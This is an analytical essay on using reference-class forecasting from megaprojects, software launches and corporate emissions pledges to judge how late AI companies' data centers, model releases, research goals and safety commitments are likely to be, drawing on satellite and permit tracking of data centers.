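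Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to struggle with key weapons development timelines* (2026) reports that the auditors also found programs that had postponed interim milestones without changing their delivery dates, and others that had set no new delivery date. Tracking only the official delivery dates would have missed these delays. An AI company could likewise keep a deadline unchanged long after its engineers have fallen behind, so outsiders should track interim milestones where they can.

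The Pentagon has a separate route for rapid prototyping and fielding, on which programs should take no more than five years. But GAO reported in 2025 that even these programs faced delays in developing their technologies.

### Which projects get into the databases

Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui, who preferred the budget at contract signing, also called the 258 projects in Flyvbjerg's original transport study unrepresentative and accused the researchers of cherry-picking. Flyvbjerg and colleagues replied that they had included every project with valid and reliable data. They agreed that the sample was unrepresentative, but argued that this made overruns look too small. Organizations that keep good records probably manage their projects better, and managers with embarrassing results have reason to withhold them or provide the most flattering estimate.

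The IT study has the same kind of selection. Only 29 of the 367 firms approached agreed to share data, and the researchers left out terminated projects because organizations rarely track what these finally cost. *The Oxford Olympics Study 2016* (Flyvbjerg, Stewart and Budzier, 2016) found usable budgets and final costs for only 19 of the 30 Games since 1960.

Selection could also make overruns look too large. Some of the data come from auditors' reports, and auditors have more reason to investigate a project that has gone wrong. Flyvbjerg and colleagues say their results hold across source types. But in their IT data, public-sector projects cost 2.1 times their estimates on average and private ones 1.4 times, although the two groups had similar tails. The private figure is the more natural starting point for an AI company.

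Data from other researchers support Flyvbjerg's finding that overruns are common, but not his exact figure for their size. Flyvbjerg and colleagues point out that 55 of 58 Australian transport projects in one of Love's own studies went over budget, even when measured from contract signing. The Grattan Institute, an Australian think tank, found that 65% of 51 projects went over budget, with an average overrun of 52%. The comparable figures in Flyvbjerg's transport data are 86% and 28%.

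Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui also put more weight on changes in scope, or what is being built. Flyvbjerg and Budzier answer that planners underestimate how much the scope will change, so the root cause is still optimism or politics. A forecaster can use the records without settling this dispute, but scope changes affect what an overrun means. If an owner adds two stations to a railway and the cost rises by 30%, the database shows a 30% overrun, even if the planners priced the original line perfectly. A company that doubles the size of a data center halfway through construction would likewise seem to have a large cost overrun.

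Outsiders' hardest problem is that they can't check most of the records. Flyvbjerg and colleagues would like to publish their data, but sources often insist on confidentiality. The figures for dams show why this matters. The Muskrat Falls report gives an average cost overrun of 96% for 269 hydroelectric dams, and the 2026 comparison gives 75% for 300. Adding 31 dams could lower the average that much only if the added dams had cost almost nothing, so the researchers must have corrected, reclassified or removed some earlier entries.

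There may have been good reasons for the changes. One Yugoslav dam, Višegrad, has a recorded overrun of 5,142% and accounts for 19 of the 96 percentage points in the mean. It was built from 1980 to 1995, a period that included hyperinflation, so its cost in constant prices is doubtful. But only someone with access to the database can see what changed. The median is safer to use because one extreme value hardly affects it. In the Muskrat Falls report, the median overrun was 32% for cost and 27% for schedule.

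Flyvbjerg's figures start at the final investment decision and exclude earlier slippage like that in the Dutch transport estimates, so even accurate records may understate delays measured from a company's first announcement. The organizers of the 2012 London Olympics roughly doubled their budget two years after winning the bid, finished slightly below the new figure and announced that the Games had come in under budget. If a company announces an opening date for a data center before it has committed the money, a forecaster who applies Flyvbjerg's percentages to that date will probably still predict too early an opening.

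## Tests of whether reference-class forecasts are accurate

Records of past overruns help a forecaster only if using them to correct new estimates makes those estimates more accurate. Britain's Department for Transport has corrected its estimates this way since 2004, and several other governments have followed. Researchers have therefore had time to test the method, though mostly on costs, and some of the tests are weaker evidence than they appear to be.

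### How to calculate an uplift

*Survival of the Un-fittest* (Flyvbjerg, 2013) gives the example of a railway that planners expect to cost £4 billion. Investors willing to accept a 50% risk of an overrun should add 40% (£1.6 billion) to that estimate, while those who accept only a 10% risk should add 68% (£2.7 billion).

To find these percentages, a forecaster ranks the past projects by overrun and works out, for each size of overrun, what share of projects stayed at or below it. This is the cumulative distribution. The forecaster picks the certainty they want and reads off the overrun that goes with it:

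Uplift for certainty *p* = the smallest overrun that at least a share *p* of past projects did not exceed

Corrected estimate = original estimate × (1 + uplift)

Flyvbjerg based the first British uplifts for roads on a class of 172 road projects. Of these, 80% overran by 32% or less, so a P80 estimate for a new road requires an uplift of 32%. The equivalent uplift for a railway is 57%.

The right level of certainty depends on who is using the forecast. A government with hundreds of projects can budget at P50, because savings on some will cover overruns on others. The owner of a single project who can't get more money should use P80 or higher. Schedules are usually more like the single-project case, because time saved on one project can't be transferred to another that is late. Anyone who needs a safeguard in place before a dangerous system exists should therefore use the P80 date.

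### Roads in Hong Kong

Flyvbjerg, Hon and Fok (2016), in *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's major roadworks projects*, collected data on 25 road projects that each cost more than 100 million Hong Kong dollars. They could calculate a separate uplift for each of three stages because the government had recorded estimates at each one.

| Stage of the estimate | Cost, P50 | Cost, P80 | Schedule, P50 | Schedule, P80 |
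|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project accepted in principle | 13% | 44% | 26% | 75% |
| Money earmarked | 7% | 34% | 22% | 53% |
| Funding approved | −1% | 14% | 8% | 26% |

A road that planners first expected to take six years would need a schedule of about 7.6 years to have a 50% chance of finishing on time (P50), and 10.5 years to have an 80% chance (P80). By the time legislators approved the funding, the typical cost estimate was about right, but nine in ten projects still finished late. Measured from the first stage, the average schedule overrun was 58%, compared with 38% in an international sample of 863 roads.

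To check the cost uplifts, Flyvbjerg and colleagues took 18 projects, left out one at a time, and calculated the uplift from the other 17. The P50 uplift would have covered the omitted project's overrun in 9 of the 18 cases and the P80 uplift in 14, or 78%. They concluded that the reference class was robust.

But almost any data would have produced this result. If we remove one of the nine smallest of 18 different overruns, the median of the rest is above it, and if we remove one of the nine largest, the median is below it. The P50 score is therefore always nine out of 18. By similar reasoning, the P80 score could only have been 13 or 14. The check confirms that the researchers calculated the uplifts correctly, but it can't show that future roads will have similar overruns.

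### Comparisons with other methods

A better test is to forecast projects that weren't used to set the uplift, then compare the errors with those of another method. Oxford Global Projects reviewed such studies for the British government in *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (2020). The consultancy holds Flyvbjerg's database and makes reference-class forecasts for clients, so it isn't neutral, but it describes results both for and against the method.

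The largest of these studies, by Bayram and Al-Jibouri, covered 420 public building projects in Turkey. They calculated uplifts from three quarters of the projects and tested them on the rest. Their error measures included the mean absolute percentage error, the average percentage by which forecasts were too high or too low. Reference-class forecasting was the most accurate method before a building had been designed. Once the design was finished, simple regression and one type of neural network were more accurate.

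Batselier and Vanhoucke (2016), in *Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management*, compared reference-class forecasting with two common alternatives, Monte Carlo simulation and earned value management, on 56 construction projects. Monte Carlo simulation repeatedly adds up randomly drawn costs and durations for the parts of a project, while earned value management updates the forecast from progress so far. Reference-class forecasting had the lowest mean absolute percentage error for both cost and time. The researchers tried four reference classes, from the whole sector down to a single company, and the single-company class gave the best cost forecasts. Reference-class forecasts were also the most stable, which was inevitable because they were made once and never updated.

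A later study that shares an author with this one, *Reference Class Forecasting to improve time and cost forecasts* by Servranckx, Vanhoucke and Aouam, reports preliminary results for 52 projects. The method improved accuracy by an average of 4.3 percentage points for time and 2.6 for cost. Matching projects on one property, such as industry or size, improved the time forecasts by 2.2 points, while matching on five improved them by 6.9.

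When Servranckx and colleagues also raised the uplift to allow for the spread of past errors, accuracy was 6.4 points lower for time and 4.1 points lower for cost than with no correction. They suspect the larger uplift overcorrected the forecasts. A P80 date is sensible for planning, but using it as a best guess would cause a similar problem because most projects will finish before it.

Other results are mixed or hard to interpret. At Sydney Water, 11 projects that used past data to price the risk of each component finished 3.5% below the contract price on average, while 30 conventionally estimated projects finished 5.2% above it. These figures start at contract award, so they provide little evidence about the accuracy of earlier promises. In a study of Saudi infrastructure, a regression on the causes of past overruns was more accurate than reference-class forecasting on several measures,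 including mean absolute percentage error.

Oxford Global Projects also cites two studies, one of nine offshore wind farms and one of ten, as evidence that the method makes projects more likely to finish on time and on budget. But adding 30% to the schedule, as those studies recommend, would make any project more likely to finish on time, whether or not the forecast was accurate.

There is less evidence from outside construction. In a study of 399 political forecasters, those trained in probabilistic reasoning made more accurate forecasts, and using comparison classes and base rates contributed most to the gain. This is encouraging for people who forecast AI milestones by judgment, though they would still have to find a suitable comparison class.

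### British projects since 2004

British transport planners have used official uplifts for over twenty years, so their projects should provide the best evidence. Flyvbjerg and colleagues say that several projects were canceled because of the forecasts, and that projects planned this way have had smaller overruns than others, but they give no sample size or error figure for this claim. They quote one transport official, who said in 2012 that costs were under control and that the uplifts were "too high against the actual delivery". Some of the improvement could come from larger budgets, or from canceling the weakest projects.

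In 2020 Oxford Global Projects recalculated the uplifts with much more data.

| Project type | Projects, 2004 and 2020 | P50 uplift, 2004 and 2020 | P80 uplift, 2004 and 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rail | 46 and 355 | 40% and 19% | 57% and 60% |
| Roads | 172 and 977 | 15% and 16% | 32% and 47% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 34 and 117 | 23% and 20% | 55% and 62% |

Flyvbjerg's £4 billion railway would now need £760 million more for a P50 estimate, less than half the earlier amount. The official was therefore probably right that the typical uplift for rail was too high, but the old P80 uplift for roads was too low. The larger classes probably include many of the original projects, so this comparison tests how much the uplifts depend on the sample, not how well they predicted later projects.

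The new figures also don't measure whether projects stayed within their corrected budgets, because they compare final costs with the estimate before any allowance for risk. The Department for Transport made the same point in a covering note to a study of rail projects. An "optimism bias" of 20% on this measure doesn't mean planners underforecast the cost by 20%, since they may also have set aside a contingency.

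The update includes uplifts for earlier planning stages, which would be useful for judging a company's first announcement. But for rail, roads, bridges and tunnels, and buildings, the P80 cost uplift is exactly 17 points higher at the middle stage than at the final decision, and 61 points higher at the earliest stage. Separate measurements are unlikely to have produced identical differences, so the consultants probably estimated one effect and added it to every type. The P50 uplifts are the same at every stage. The evidence on early promises is therefore much weaker than the number of projects suggests.

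### Denmark's railway signals

In January 2009 the Danish parliament granted 23.6 billion kroner to replace all the signals on the country's railways. Rail Net Denmark, which runs the network, had set the budget by reference-class forecasting. The plan was to finish the Copenhagen commuter lines in 2018 and the main lines in 2021, according to Rigsrevisionen (2017), Denmark's national auditor. In October 2016 the transport ministry postponed these dates to 2021 and 2023.

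The new dates were probably too early as well. Themsen (2019), in *The processes of public megaproject cost estimation*, reports that new managers later announced a delay of at least nine years. They also expected to spend the whole reserve of 4.3 billion kroner and to reduce the project's ambitions. If the nine years count from 2021, the schedule overrun is about 70%, above the P80 of 61% for rail in the 2020 British update.

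A single project can't establish Themsen's conclusion that reference-class forecasting does not produce more accurate cost estimates. One project in five will exceed even a perfectly calibrated P80 forecast, and Rail Net Denmark had used the method for the budget, which overran far less visibly than the schedule. The case is better evidence about how people apply the method. *The C-BA method*, a review and proposed alternative by Mariani, Cellerino and colleagues from the Politecnico di Milano, summarizes Themsen as finding that the experts still relied on their own biased views when they chose the reference class.

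### How the method fails

A reference class can be too broad or too small. Mariani and colleagues cite infrastructure research in which reference-class forecasting became the worst of the methods for setting contingencies when the class wasn't specific enough. Oxford Global Projects considers fewer than 20 projects too few, and even with 20, the P80 uplift depends on the overruns of the four or five worst projects. In the study by Servranckx and colleagues, it was generally better to use more similar projects even if that left fewer of them, up to a point.

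Planners may also treat the uplift as money to spend. Flyvbjerg repeats a construction saying that reserves get spent because they are there. In Hong Kong, Flyvbjerg and colleagues found no strong evidence of this, as half of the projects cost less than their first estimate. They still suggest splitting the reserve, with a contract manager controlling about 10%, the project manager another 10%, and officials overseeing the whole portfolio a further 20%. A company could use up extra time in the same way if it adopts a cautious outside forecast as its new deadline. An outsider who keeps the forecast separate from the deadline avoids this problem.

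A related mistake is to add an uplift to an estimate that already has a margin. In the Hong Kong study, the early cost estimates were too high once the planners' own contingencies were included. When an AI company announces a date, outsiders usually can't tell whether it is the engineers' best guess or a later date with slack added.

Planners often argue that their project is an exception. The promoters of a second tram line in Edinburgh added 25% to a base cost of £255 million. The engineering firm Ove Arup reviewed the plan in 2004, applied the official rail uplift of 57% instead, and got a P80 estimate of £400 million. The official guidance allowed a smaller uplift if the promoters had strong evidence that they had reduced the risks, but Ove Arup found their case weak. It thought even 57% might be too low because the plan was at an early stage.

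Flyvbjerg says such evidence must show that the planners estimate significantly better than the people behind the past projects did. An AI company may have excellent engineers and AI tools that speed up their work, but its planners have probably already included those advantages in their estimates. A record of meeting the dates the company first announced would be better evidence.

Finally, past projects may no longer resemble current ones. Flyvbjerg found no improvement in transport cost estimates over 70 years, but estimates in Hong Kong improved around 1993, when the government introduced a new way of assessing risk. The researchers therefore left older projects out of the reference class. Official uplifts could have a similar effect, since planners who know that someone will check their estimates may make more honest ones. The old uplift would then be too large.

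Reference-class forecasting is harder to apply to new technology. Locatelli (2018), in *Why are Megaprojects, Including Nuclear Power Plants, Delivered Overbudget and Late?*, argues that it doesn't apply to reactors whose designs differ radically from earlier ones. Where the designs are reasonably similar, he prefers to compare construction times rather than costs, because inflation, exchange rates and financing terms don't distort them. This helps forecasters of AI milestones somewhat, since they mostly care about dates. They can also check whether newer projects in a class have done better or worse than older ones, although dropping the older ones leaves fewer projects to forecast from.

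## Which past projects and promises AI programs resemble

A forecaster who compares a planned data center to the solar projects in the Muskrat Falls report will add nothing to its schedule, because those projects had an average schedule overrun of zero. Comparing it to nuclear plants instead will add 65%. To choose between these comparisons, the forecaster needs some idea of which features make projects late. Six features seem likely to matter, and AI promises differ on most of them.

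| Feature | Data center | Model release | Research goal | Safety commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated units or one-off design | Repeated server halls, but each site has its own power and cooling problems | New model, familiar process | One-off | A yearly audit repeats, a new security system doesn't |
| Outside permits and power | Essential | Only for the computers it runs on | Only for the computers it runs on | Rarely needed |
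| Research uncertainty | Low | Moderate | High | Low for a report, high for a new safeguard |
| Who sets the date | The company, but utilities and lenders constrain it | The company | The company | Usually the company |
| Cost of missing it | Lost revenue and idle chips | Customers may go to rivals | Some embarrassment | Usually small |
| Can the company withdraw? | Only at great expense once construction starts | Yes | Yes, and it can redefine success | Yes, often without anyone noticing |

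These entries are rough judgments. For example, a law might set the date of a safety report, and a research goal might matter a lot to investors.

### Repeated and one-off space missions

NASA and SpaceX provide a good test of the first feature because both send payloads into space but organize the work differently. Ansar and Flyvbjerg (2022), in *How to Solve Big Problems*, compared 181 NASA missions with 22 by SpaceX. They describe NASA's missions as large, one-off designs, whereas SpaceX reuses a few standard rockets and engines and improves them in small steps.

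| | NASA | SpaceX |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cost overrun | 90% | 1% |
| Median cost overrun | 46% | 1.5% |
| Mean schedule overrun | 57% | 40% |
| Median schedule overrun | 35% | 29% |
| Missions that finished late | 9 in 10 | 10 in 10 |
| Average time taken | 82 months | 49 months |

SpaceX worked much faster than NASA but was late at least as often. Ansar and Flyvbjerg had schedules for only 15 SpaceX missions, so the difference between SpaceX's schedule overrun and NASA's could easily be due to chance.

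The cost comparison is weaker than it looks. NASA's baseline is its estimate at the decision to build, while SpaceX's is the price in its winning bid. SpaceX doesn't publish its internal costs, so its "actual cost" is what the customer paid. NASA had moved to fixed-price contracts for this kind of work, under which the customer pays roughly the agreed price whatever the mission costs SpaceX. Ansar and Flyvbjerg acknowledge that the baselines favor SpaceX, but they argue that the gap is too large to be an accounting effect. They note that NASA verified a development cost of about $390 million for SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket and estimated that it would have spent at least $1.7 billion itself. These figures are good evidence that SpaceX developed the rocket cheaply, but not that it forecast its own costs accurately.

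The later baseline should also have made SpaceX's schedules look better, but all 15 missions were late. Ansar and Flyvbjerg think this was mostly because SpaceX's founder, Elon Musk, strategically announces optimistic dates to motivate his staff and to attract customers and investors. To explain why speed matters so much to him, Musk has estimated that a delay at Tesla's Nevada factory would cost more than a billion dollars a month in lost revenue. Losing that much gives a company a strong reason to work fast, but not necessarily to announce realistic dates.

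### Energy projects, chip factories and a supercomputer

A large data center contains many near-identical racks of computers, so it has some of the repetition of a solar or wind farm. It can also open in stages. Ansar and Flyvbjerg report that Tesla's Nevada factory was earning revenue in less than a year, whereas the conventional approach would typically have taken five years.

A solar farm can work with a few panels missing, but a server hall is useless without electricity or cooling. Wind farms seem a closer match because they combine repeated units with heavy equipment, foundations and a grid connection. Coal, oil and gas plants have fewer repeated units but are relevant where a company builds its own generators to avoid waiting for a grid connection.

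Like data centers, chip factories are large and depend on specialist workers, scarce equipment and a few large customers. TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, had hoped to start production in Arizona by late 2024, but in July 2023 it said production would probably start in 2025. Its chairman, Mark Liu, blamed a shortage of skilled workers, according to Fortune (2023). Six months later TSMC postponed its second Arizona factory from 2026 to 2027 or 2028. The Japan Times (2024) quotes Liu as saying that decisions about overseas plants depended on customers' needs and government subsidies.

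TSMC has since kept closer to its revised plan. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reports that by July 2026 the first factory was increasing production and contributing to profits. The second was due to receive equipment in the last quarter of the year. *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (GeekRadar, 2026) gives a target of the second half of 2027 for volume production there, roughly a year later than the original date but at the early end of the revised range.

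The schedule for Intel's Ohio factories has slipped much further. The construction magazine ENR reports that the target date for the first factory moved from 2025 to 2027, and then to 2030 or 2031. Construction began in 2022, according to Intel's *Ohio One Construction Timeline Update* (2025), so a three-year plan has become one of eight or nine years, a schedule overrun of roughly 170% to 200%. Axios' *Intel's Ohio One project delayed until at least 2030* (2025) describes the latest delay as the second major one.

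But much of the delay was Intel's choice. An Intel executive told employees that production had to start in line with "broader market demand". *Slow progress continues at Intel's New Albany semiconductor fab* (Vugrincic, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the company still planned to open by 2031 and was adjusting its timeline to customer demand. The overrun is therefore weak evidence of how long it takes to build a chip factory, but better evidence of what might happen to half-built data centers if demand for AI fell.

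National supercomputers are the closest match to AI programs in what they contain. Aurora, at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, was planned to run at 180 petaflops, or 180 million billion calculations a second. *Retooled Aurora Supercomputer Will Be Americas First Exascale System* (Feldman, 2017) describes how the US Department of Energy replaced this plan with one for a machine more than five times as fast. Fact sheets from the laboratory's computing facility (ALCF, 2020; ALCF, 2021) record the next change of date. Tom's Hardware's *Aurora supercomputer is now fully operational, available to researchers* and ALCF's *Aurora's First Year* cover the machine's later history.

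| Date | Plan or event |
|---|---|
| 2015 | Plan for a 180-petaflop machine in 2018 |
| 2017 | New plan for more than 1,000 petaflops, with delivery in early 2021 and full acceptance in early 2022 |
| May 2020 | Delivery still planned for 2021 |
| April 2021 | Delivery now planned for 2022 |
| June 2023 | Hardware in place |
| May 2024 | Machine reaches 1,000 petaflops |
| January 2025 | Machine opens to researchers generally |

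The hardware installation and the opening to researchers both overran the 2017 plan's schedule by about two thirds. The overrun against the 2015 plan was around 200%, but nobody built the machine in that plan, so it is more accurate to call the 2015 promise dropped than late.

Intel caused most of Aurora's trouble. It discontinued the processors for the first design, and then a new manufacturing process delayed the chips for the second. Companies take the same risk when they announce data centers for a future generation of chips, but not when they use chips already in mass production. Aurora opened for general use 19 months after its hardware was installed, so an observer who only counted racks would have thought it was finished long before most researchers could use it.

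TSMC, Intel and Aurora are well known partly because of their delays, and three cases are too few to form a distribution. Wind farms are a better starting point for a typical data center, followed by fossil-fuel plants. Those three cases are more useful for showing that a supplier or a change in demand can double a schedule.

### Enterprise IT and software announced in advance

New AI models resemble IT projects in that both are software. Flyvbjerg and colleagues review four common explanations for the extreme cost overruns in IT: immature technology, intangible products, ambiguous goals and resistance from the people affected. Their data neither prove nor rule out these explanations. The first three also apply to AI models to some extent. But an enterprise IT project usually has to do a specified job and fit one organization's existing systems. The developer of an AI model can decide what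 the model has to do, release a weaker version, or give it a different name.

In these respects a model release is more like a commercial software product that its maker announces before it is ready. Bayus, Jain and Rao (2001) studied 123 major software products that companies had announced in advance between 1985 and 1995, and found that 47% arrived more than three months late.

The products in the sample were boxed software from an era of slower releases, and a three-month delay matters more when companies bring out several models a year. The sample also seems to include only products that eventually went on sale, which would leave out canceled ones. AI models can be canceled too, as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra was. In a 1995 survey of 8,000 US software projects, the consultancy Standish Group found that developers canceled more than 30% before completion. It also found that 84% missed their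 deadline, their budget or some of their planned features, but because that figure combines all three, we can't tell from it how many were late.

Software companies also have a motive to announce products too early. In the model in *Vaporware, Suddenware, and Trueware*, an established firm may falsely announce a product to discourage a rival from developing the same thing. *VAPORWARE*, by Choi, Kristiansen and Nahm (2010), treats such announcements as "cheap talk", meaning claims that cost nothing to make, but in its model they can still convey some information about the product's quality because the firm has a reputation to consider. AI companies compete closely enough for both models to be relevant, and a company's past announcements should help readers judge how seriously to take its next one.

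Missing a product date can be expensive, which limits how optimistic companies can be when they announce one. Hendricks and Singhal (1997) examined 101 firms that missed deadlines for introducing products and found that their market value fell by 5.25% on average when they announced the delay. Investors had evidently believed the original dates, at least in part.

### Corporate emissions pledges

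Safety commitments are more like companies' promises to cut greenhouse gas emissions. A company makes either kind of promise voluntarily, picks the target and the year, and reports on its own progress. It gets good publicity when it announces the promise and has to do the work afterward, when fewer people are paying attention. Emissions pledges are also common enough to study statistically. *Emission Impossible* (Tonello, 2026) reports that 84% of S&P 500 companies disclosed a climate target in 2025.

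The best evidence on how such promises end is Jiang and colleagues' study of emissions targets that expired in 2020. They used firms' annual disclosures to CDP, a nonprofit that collects climate data. They included only targets that ran for more than three years and covered at least 80% of a firm's direct emissions or of the emissions from its purchased energy.

| Outcome | Firms | Share | Meaning |
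|---|---|---|---|
| Achieved | 633 | 61% | The firm reported that it had reached the target |
| Failed | 88 | 8% | The firm's final disclosure showed that it had missed |
| Disappeared | 320 | 31% | The firm stopped disclosing progress before the final year's results |

Some of the firms whose targets disappeared had replaced them with more ambitious targets for later years, so not all of them should count as failures. Jiang and colleagues could check the disappeared targets for cutting total emissions, and found that firms would have missed 63% of them. If the miss rate was the same for the other disappeared targets, about 28% of all the firms missed their targets, more than three times the share that reported missing them.

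Firms whose targets later disappeared had been more likely to fall behind in earlier years, which suggests that some stopped reporting because they expected to miss. The pandemic doesn't explain most of the disappearances, as only 15% of these targets disappeared in 2020. The failed targets also weren't unusually ambitious.

Outsiders rarely noticed a failure. All twelve firms that issued press releases about their results had succeeded. Jiang and colleagues found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 failed firms. Of these firms, 26 acknowledged missing their targets, only 16 of them in plain words such as "failed". The media covered 48 of the successful firms, three of the failed ones and none of those whose targets had disappeared. The three failed firms in the news had all admitted the failure themselves.

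Jiang and colleagues also found no significant change in share prices or trading volumes when the failures became public. Firms that missed their targets saw no significant drop in the tone of their media coverage or in their environmental ratings, and their shareholders didn't put forward more environmental proposals. Announcing the targets had improved both coverage and ratings, though it hadn't moved share prices. A firm could therefore benefit from making a promise and face no significant penalty for breaking it, unlike the firms that lost market value over late products.

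Kraft Heinz and FedEx may be exceptions. Their failures made headlines, and over the following days their shares fell by 5.8% and 4.2% relative to expected returns. Both companies received environmental proposals from shareholders the next year. Two cases are too few to show that the headlines caused the share price falls or the proposals. If publicity does have such an effect, firms that admit missing their targets fare worse than firms that miss them and say nothing.

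Disclosure rules may not solve the problem. In countries with mandatory environmental disclosure, firms achieved fewer of their targets, mainly because more targets disappeared. Jiang and colleagues suggest that firms under pressure may find it less damaging to drop a target quietly than to miss it, or that firms elsewhere may overstate their success. A law that required AI companies to publish safety goals could have the same result unless it also required them to publish the outcomes.

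AI safety commitments may well do worse than the 61% figure. The firms reported their own results, and those with 2020 targets had better environmental records than other firms that reported to CDP. Emissions can also fall because a factory closes or people stop flying, as many did in 2020, but a company has to carry out a security audit deliberately. A promise to test a model "thoroughly" is also easier to reinterpret than a promise to cut emissions by a fifth. On the other hand, researchers and journalists closely watch the few leading AI companies. Some of these companies' safety goals are also due within months, so the people who set them will probably still be there.

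Some safety commitments require a lot of engineering, such as a new system to protect a model from theft. For these, IT projects are a useful second reference class. Forecasters can use the emissions study to estimate whether the company will report a result at all, and IT project records to estimate how late the system will be if the company finishes it.

### The reference-class problem

Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing between possible classes the reference-class problem. Suppose a company plans to finish a data center in 24 months. If we apply the average schedule overrun for solar farms, the forecast is 24 months. It rises to 29 months with the average for wind farms, 33 with the average for fossil-fuel plants, and 40 with Aurora's overrun. No calculation can identify the correct class, because the data center has something in common with all of them.

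The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended basing forecasts on the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. For an AI data center, that would ideally be other AI data centers, but their record is short. The forecaster then has to judge which wider class is similar enough, which can reintroduce bias. A forecaster could choose solar farms to get an early date or Intel's Ohio factories to get a late one. It helps to choose the class and write down the reasons before looking up the overruns. Using two classes also helps, because the gap between their forecasts gives some idea of how much the choice affects the result.

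Ansar and Flyvbjerg give a reason to doubt the more basic objection that AI is too new for any past project to be relevant. They note that promoters like to describe their projects as unique or the first of their kind, and they consider such projects especially likely to go wrong. If they are right, AI's novelty is a reason to expect a longer delay. Many causes of delay also have little to do with a project's novelty. TSMC lacked skilled workers, Aurora lacked a supplier's chips and Intel lacked customers, and an AI company could run into any of these problems.

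SpaceX is an interesting test case because its founder set out to do things differently from NASA. A forecast based on NASA's record would have been far too pessimistic about SpaceX's costs, at least about what customers would pay, but NASA's median schedule overrun of 35% would have come close to SpaceX's actual 29%. SpaceX finished its projects much faster than NASA, but it had also promised much shorter schedules, so the percentage overruns were similar. This fits Kahneman and Tversky's argument for comparing projects by percentage overrun. However, SpaceX is only one company, and its founder is known for optimistic dates.

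The objection is more convincing for research goals. SpaceX's engineers knew that a rocket could reach orbit, but nobody knows how much work remains before an AI system can do a researcher's whole job. Adding 35% to a planned duration helps little if that duration was a guess. AI may also speed up the research, so a goal could be met early, and past projects can't show how large that effect will be. In such cases the outside view is more a reason to doubt a date than a way to calculate a better one.

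### The best available classes

A company's own past promises should gradually replace the classes below as its record grows, because Batselier and Vanhoucke got their best cost forecasts from a single company's projects. Until then, the energy figures apply best to a date the company gives when it commits to build. The IT figure comes from public-sector projects.

| AI promise | Best class | What it predicts | Second-best class | What it predicts |
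|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data center | Wind farms | 64% late, average schedule overrun of 22% | Coal, oil and gas plants | 76% late, average schedule overrun of 36% |
| Model release | Software announced in advance | 47% more than three months late, not counting cancellations | IT projects | Average delay of 24%, with a few extreme delays |
| Research goal | NASA's one-off missions | 9 in 10 late, median schedule overrun of 35% | Corporate emissions pledges | 61% achieved by the company's own account, many of the rest unreported |
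| Safety commitment | Corporate emissions pledges | 61% reported as achieved, 8% as failed, 31% with no reported outcome | IT projects, for goals that need a lot of engineering | Average delay of 24%, with a few extreme delays |

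## Satellite images, permits and filings on AI data centers

Companies have now finished enough AI data centers, and missed enough target dates, for outsiders to start to check how well wind farms and fossil-fuel plants serve as stand-ins for them. Several firms track the sites through satellite images and public documents. Their estimates of how much 2026 capacity will be late range from about 30% to two thirds, mostly because they count different projects.

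### What outsiders can see

A large AI data center is hard to hide. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group, publishes a free database of the biggest ones, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its researchers recognize them in satellite images. They look for cooling units on or around the building, rows of backup generators, and a substation. Free low-resolution images are good enough to date the clearing of land and the completion of a roof. With sharper images, the researchers can count the fans on each cooling unit and estimate how much computing the building supports:

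IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of cooling units / cooling overhead

IT power is the electricity available to the computers. The whole site typically needs 20% to 40% more at peak, because cooling and lighting also use power.

At a Google site in Omaha, this method gave a cooling capacity within 1% of the figure in a permit. Epoch AI expects its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. Its researchers once estimated 1.5 gigawatts (GW) for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, far too much for a building of that size, because they had mistaken one type of cooling equipment for another. The method is also hard to use on Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious fans outside to count.

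Satellite images can show when a builder did the work, but the promised date has to come from a document. Building filings in Texas list expected completion dates, and air permits list generators. According to *How we identified 500+ planned data centers*, by the energy project tracking firm Cleanview, publicly traded companies also often give the capacity and timing of each phase in investor presentations and quarterly filings.

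The last stage is the hardest to observe, since a finished building with cooling units on its roof may contain no working computers. SynMax, a satellite-analysis company, checks some sites with a thermal camera on a drone. Its *Vulcan Weekly Research* describes a flight over OpenAI's data center in Abilene, Texas, where warm heat exchangers showed that computers were running in the first two buildings.

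The second building's opening date is less clear. SynMax cites a trade database that gives July 31, 2025 and an announcement by the developer, Crusoe, that gives September 30. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* puts it at December 24, because construction equipment was still on site in late September. Crews began clearing the land around the end of May 2024, so the building took 14, 16 or 19 months. Against a 14-month plan, the schedule overrun would be between zero and about a third. The dates may reflect different definitions, since Epoch AI notes that some companies call a site operational when it draws power and others when its computers are online.

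### Estimates for 2025 and 2026

The most widely quoted estimate comes from Sightline Climate (2026), a market-intelligence firm, which expected 30% to 50% of the data center capacity due in 2026 to be delayed beyond that year. The firm tracks 777 data centers of more than 50 megawatts (MW) announced since 2024. About 16 gigawatts (GW) of their capacity was due in 2026. Early that year, roughly 5 GW was under construction and 11 GW had only been announced.

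This forecast is more optimistic than it sounds. Opening 50% to 70% of the 16 GW would mean 8 to 11 GW, of which 3 to 6 GW would have to come from sites where the firm saw no construction at the start of the year. Sightline Climate says construction typically takes 12 to 18 months. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports that the firm thought the unstarted capacity could open in time only if work sped up dramatically. The forecast is therefore more plausible if the firm missed some construction that was already under way.

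Latitude Media (2026) reports that 26% of the 110 projects Sightline Climate expected in 2025 were late. Sightline also found that another 10% had pushed back their opening dates. If the two groups don't overlap, over a third of the projects slipped. OK Energy Today's *Data center operators run into delays due to power demands and opposition* (2026) quotes Sightline applying the 26% to projects in one passage and to capacity in another, which could both be true only by coincidence.

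The figures Currence published in July repeat Sightline Climate's earlier forecast for 2026 and don't independently confirm it. Currence is Sightline Climate under a new name, as its founders, Zou and Taylor, explain in a letter, *The IPO boom is back, baby!*. Patrizio (2026), in *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026*, reports the same 777 projects, with 16 GW due, 5 GW under construction and 30% to 50% late. Because the figures had not been updated, the 5 GW "under construction" was about five months out of date by July.

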